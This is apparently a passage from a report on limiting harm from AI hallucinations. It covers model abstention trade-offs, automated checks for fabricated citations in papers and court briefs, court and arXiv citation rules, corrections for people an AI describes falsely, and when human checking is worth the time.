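A model that declines to answer protects readers who would not have checked, but it also withholds some right answers. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro by having it abstain whenever its two attempts at a question disagreed. This prevented errors on about 19% of questions and withheld right answers on about 10%. The share of questions without an answer rose from about 1% to about 30%.

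If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs L points, the rule is worthwhile when

19 × L > 10

or when L is above about 0.53. By this measure, even someone who thinks a wrong answer does only slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer the cautious model. The trade could be worse on everyday questions, where there are fewer errors to prevent. It could also improve as models get better at recognising what they don't know, as OpenAI's did on AA-Omniscience in 2026 without losing accuracy.

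These tests score the answers but don't track what people do after receiving them. Someone who gets "I don't know" might open a reliable source, give up, or ask another chatbot that will guess. Switching to another chatbot would undo the benefit of the first one declining, and it gives developers a commercial reason to have their models answer anyway. Princeton CITP suggests that models should abstain from legal work they can't do well, or automatically pass high-stakes legal questions to a stronger model. Passing questions on would leave fewer people without an answer than abstaining would.

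### Automatic checks before publication or filing

Software can check whether a cited work exists even when readers don't. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) proposes building such checks into the submission tools for ACL conferences, to warn authors before they submit and let organisers scan every paper. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that one tool flagged 94 of 100 invented citations that reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 had missed. But the test included no genuine citations, so it did not measure how often the tool flags real ones by mistake. Badalova and Mayr tried five other checkers and found them useful as early warnings, though they sometimes misread references, gave inconsistent results or lacked the relevant records.

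False alarms are a serious problem when AI agents check court briefs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them in legal databases and on the web. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right. Most agents found over 80% of the non-existent cases. None could reliably detect a wrong page number, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

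About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. If errors were ten times rarer and false alarms stayed as common, only about 6% of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be right, and about 24% of Claude Code's. A clerk who found that most flags were wrong might soon stop checking them. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that a CourtListener lookup did not find, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. The agents also found more than ten typing errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which were written years before lawyers had chatbots.

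Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit check references even earlier, before the author sees them. They retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that such tools almost never invent one. But they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and checking that the paper exists cannot catch that error.

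Publishers can also protect readers after a fake has been published. When Judge Castel attached one of the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* to his ruling, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis initially reproduced its text, with links to other fake cases. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented authorities and try not to link the fake citations. UNC Law Library found that only one other court had since cited that fake case, in a decision disciplining a lawyer. Judges might have avoided such a notorious case anyway, but the warning also reaches readers who would never have thought to check.

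Tests of reference checkers measure how many fake references the software can find, but not whether fewer are published after a conference or court adopts it. A conference could find out by counting the fake references in its proceedings from before and after it introduced the checks.

### Rules that hold authors to their citations

Around 40 US judges outside the bankruptcy courts had issued orders on AI by late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*. Some such orders require lawyers to disclose that they used AI. A judge who sees the disclosure knows that the filing may contain made-up material, but somebody still has to look up the cases, and a careless lawyer may not disclose anything.

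The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced its local courts' disclosure rules with a statewide rule about citations. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a false assurance with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. They don't have to establish whether AI was involved, a question that the court in *State v. Smith* could not answer. The assurance about citations is unqualified, whereas the older assurance that a filing has good grounds extends only to the best of the signer's knowledge.

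There is no good evidence yet that such rules reduce invented cases. American lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, and Liu and colleagues found that filings with fabricated citations kept increasing each year despite harsher penalties. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the mixture of local orders has done little and that the country needs a single, stricter rule. The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has probably fallen during 2026, but the decline seems to have begun before Florida's rule could have had much effect.

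A duty to check also helps only if people can check. Commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a search, and the free American ones are incomplete. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers all the country's courts, and one Canadian tribunal noted that confirming a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Another article in the National Law Review proposes that every citation in an electronic filing link to the authority. Opponents and clerks could then spot a fake far more quickly, but a person without a subscription might be unable to link to a genuine case.

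Scientific archives face a similar choice about how strict to be. arXiv bans authors for one year only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or an instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). This protects authors from a checker's false alarms. But someone still has to find the evidence, and research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that arXiv can do that at scale.

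### Corrections for the person described

People can complain to the company, go to the press or sue when an AI system describes them falsely. The known cases give a poor idea of how often complaints work, because people whose complaints succeed quickly have little reason to sue or call a journalist. In the cases that became public, the results were slow or partial. Google changed the Overview about MacIsaac only after he had lost a concert, and the Munich publishers needed a court order, which covers only particular claims.

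Westlaw can attach a warning to an invented case because the court's decision does not change, but a false claim in an AI summary may return in new words after a correction. A company could show no summary for searches that combine a person's name with a crime. Less drastically, it could rerun many versions of the search after each complaint and tell the person what came up. Even a quick correction does not reach people who have already read the false version, unless the company has kept a record of who saw it.

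### Is checking worth the time?

Checking everything in a long document could easily cancel the time that AI saves, which is the usual objection to checking. Suppose an AI summary of a file saves the letting agent ten minutes and makes 20 claims. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking every claim would take about 15 minutes against the full text, or 11 against selected paragraphs. Both are longer than the time saved. But if errors in only two of the claims could do serious damage, checking those two against the full text would take about a minute and a half.

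Many people say they already check selectively in this way. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 38.9% said an important or high-stakes subject motivated them to double-check. A participant in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe's *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Such self-reports probably overstate how much people check, as they do how much people click.

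Blanchard and colleagues noted that no study in their review had compared high-stakes subjects with ordinary ones, so it was unclear whether the subject itself makes people more careful. The screenshot experiment did compare them, and people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, whether or not the medical answers were right. High stakes can make readers warier without helping them tell which answers are false, so they still need to look things up.

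Readers may also judge the stakes by what they could lose. The agent loses little from a mistake about an eviction unless the law makes the agent's firm pay for it. To avoid relying on the agent's judgement, the firm could have its software show the court record next to any claim about an eviction, a debt or a crime, and hold back the summary until the agent has confirmed the outcome. This would take the agent a minute or so, and only for applicants whose summaries contain such a claim.
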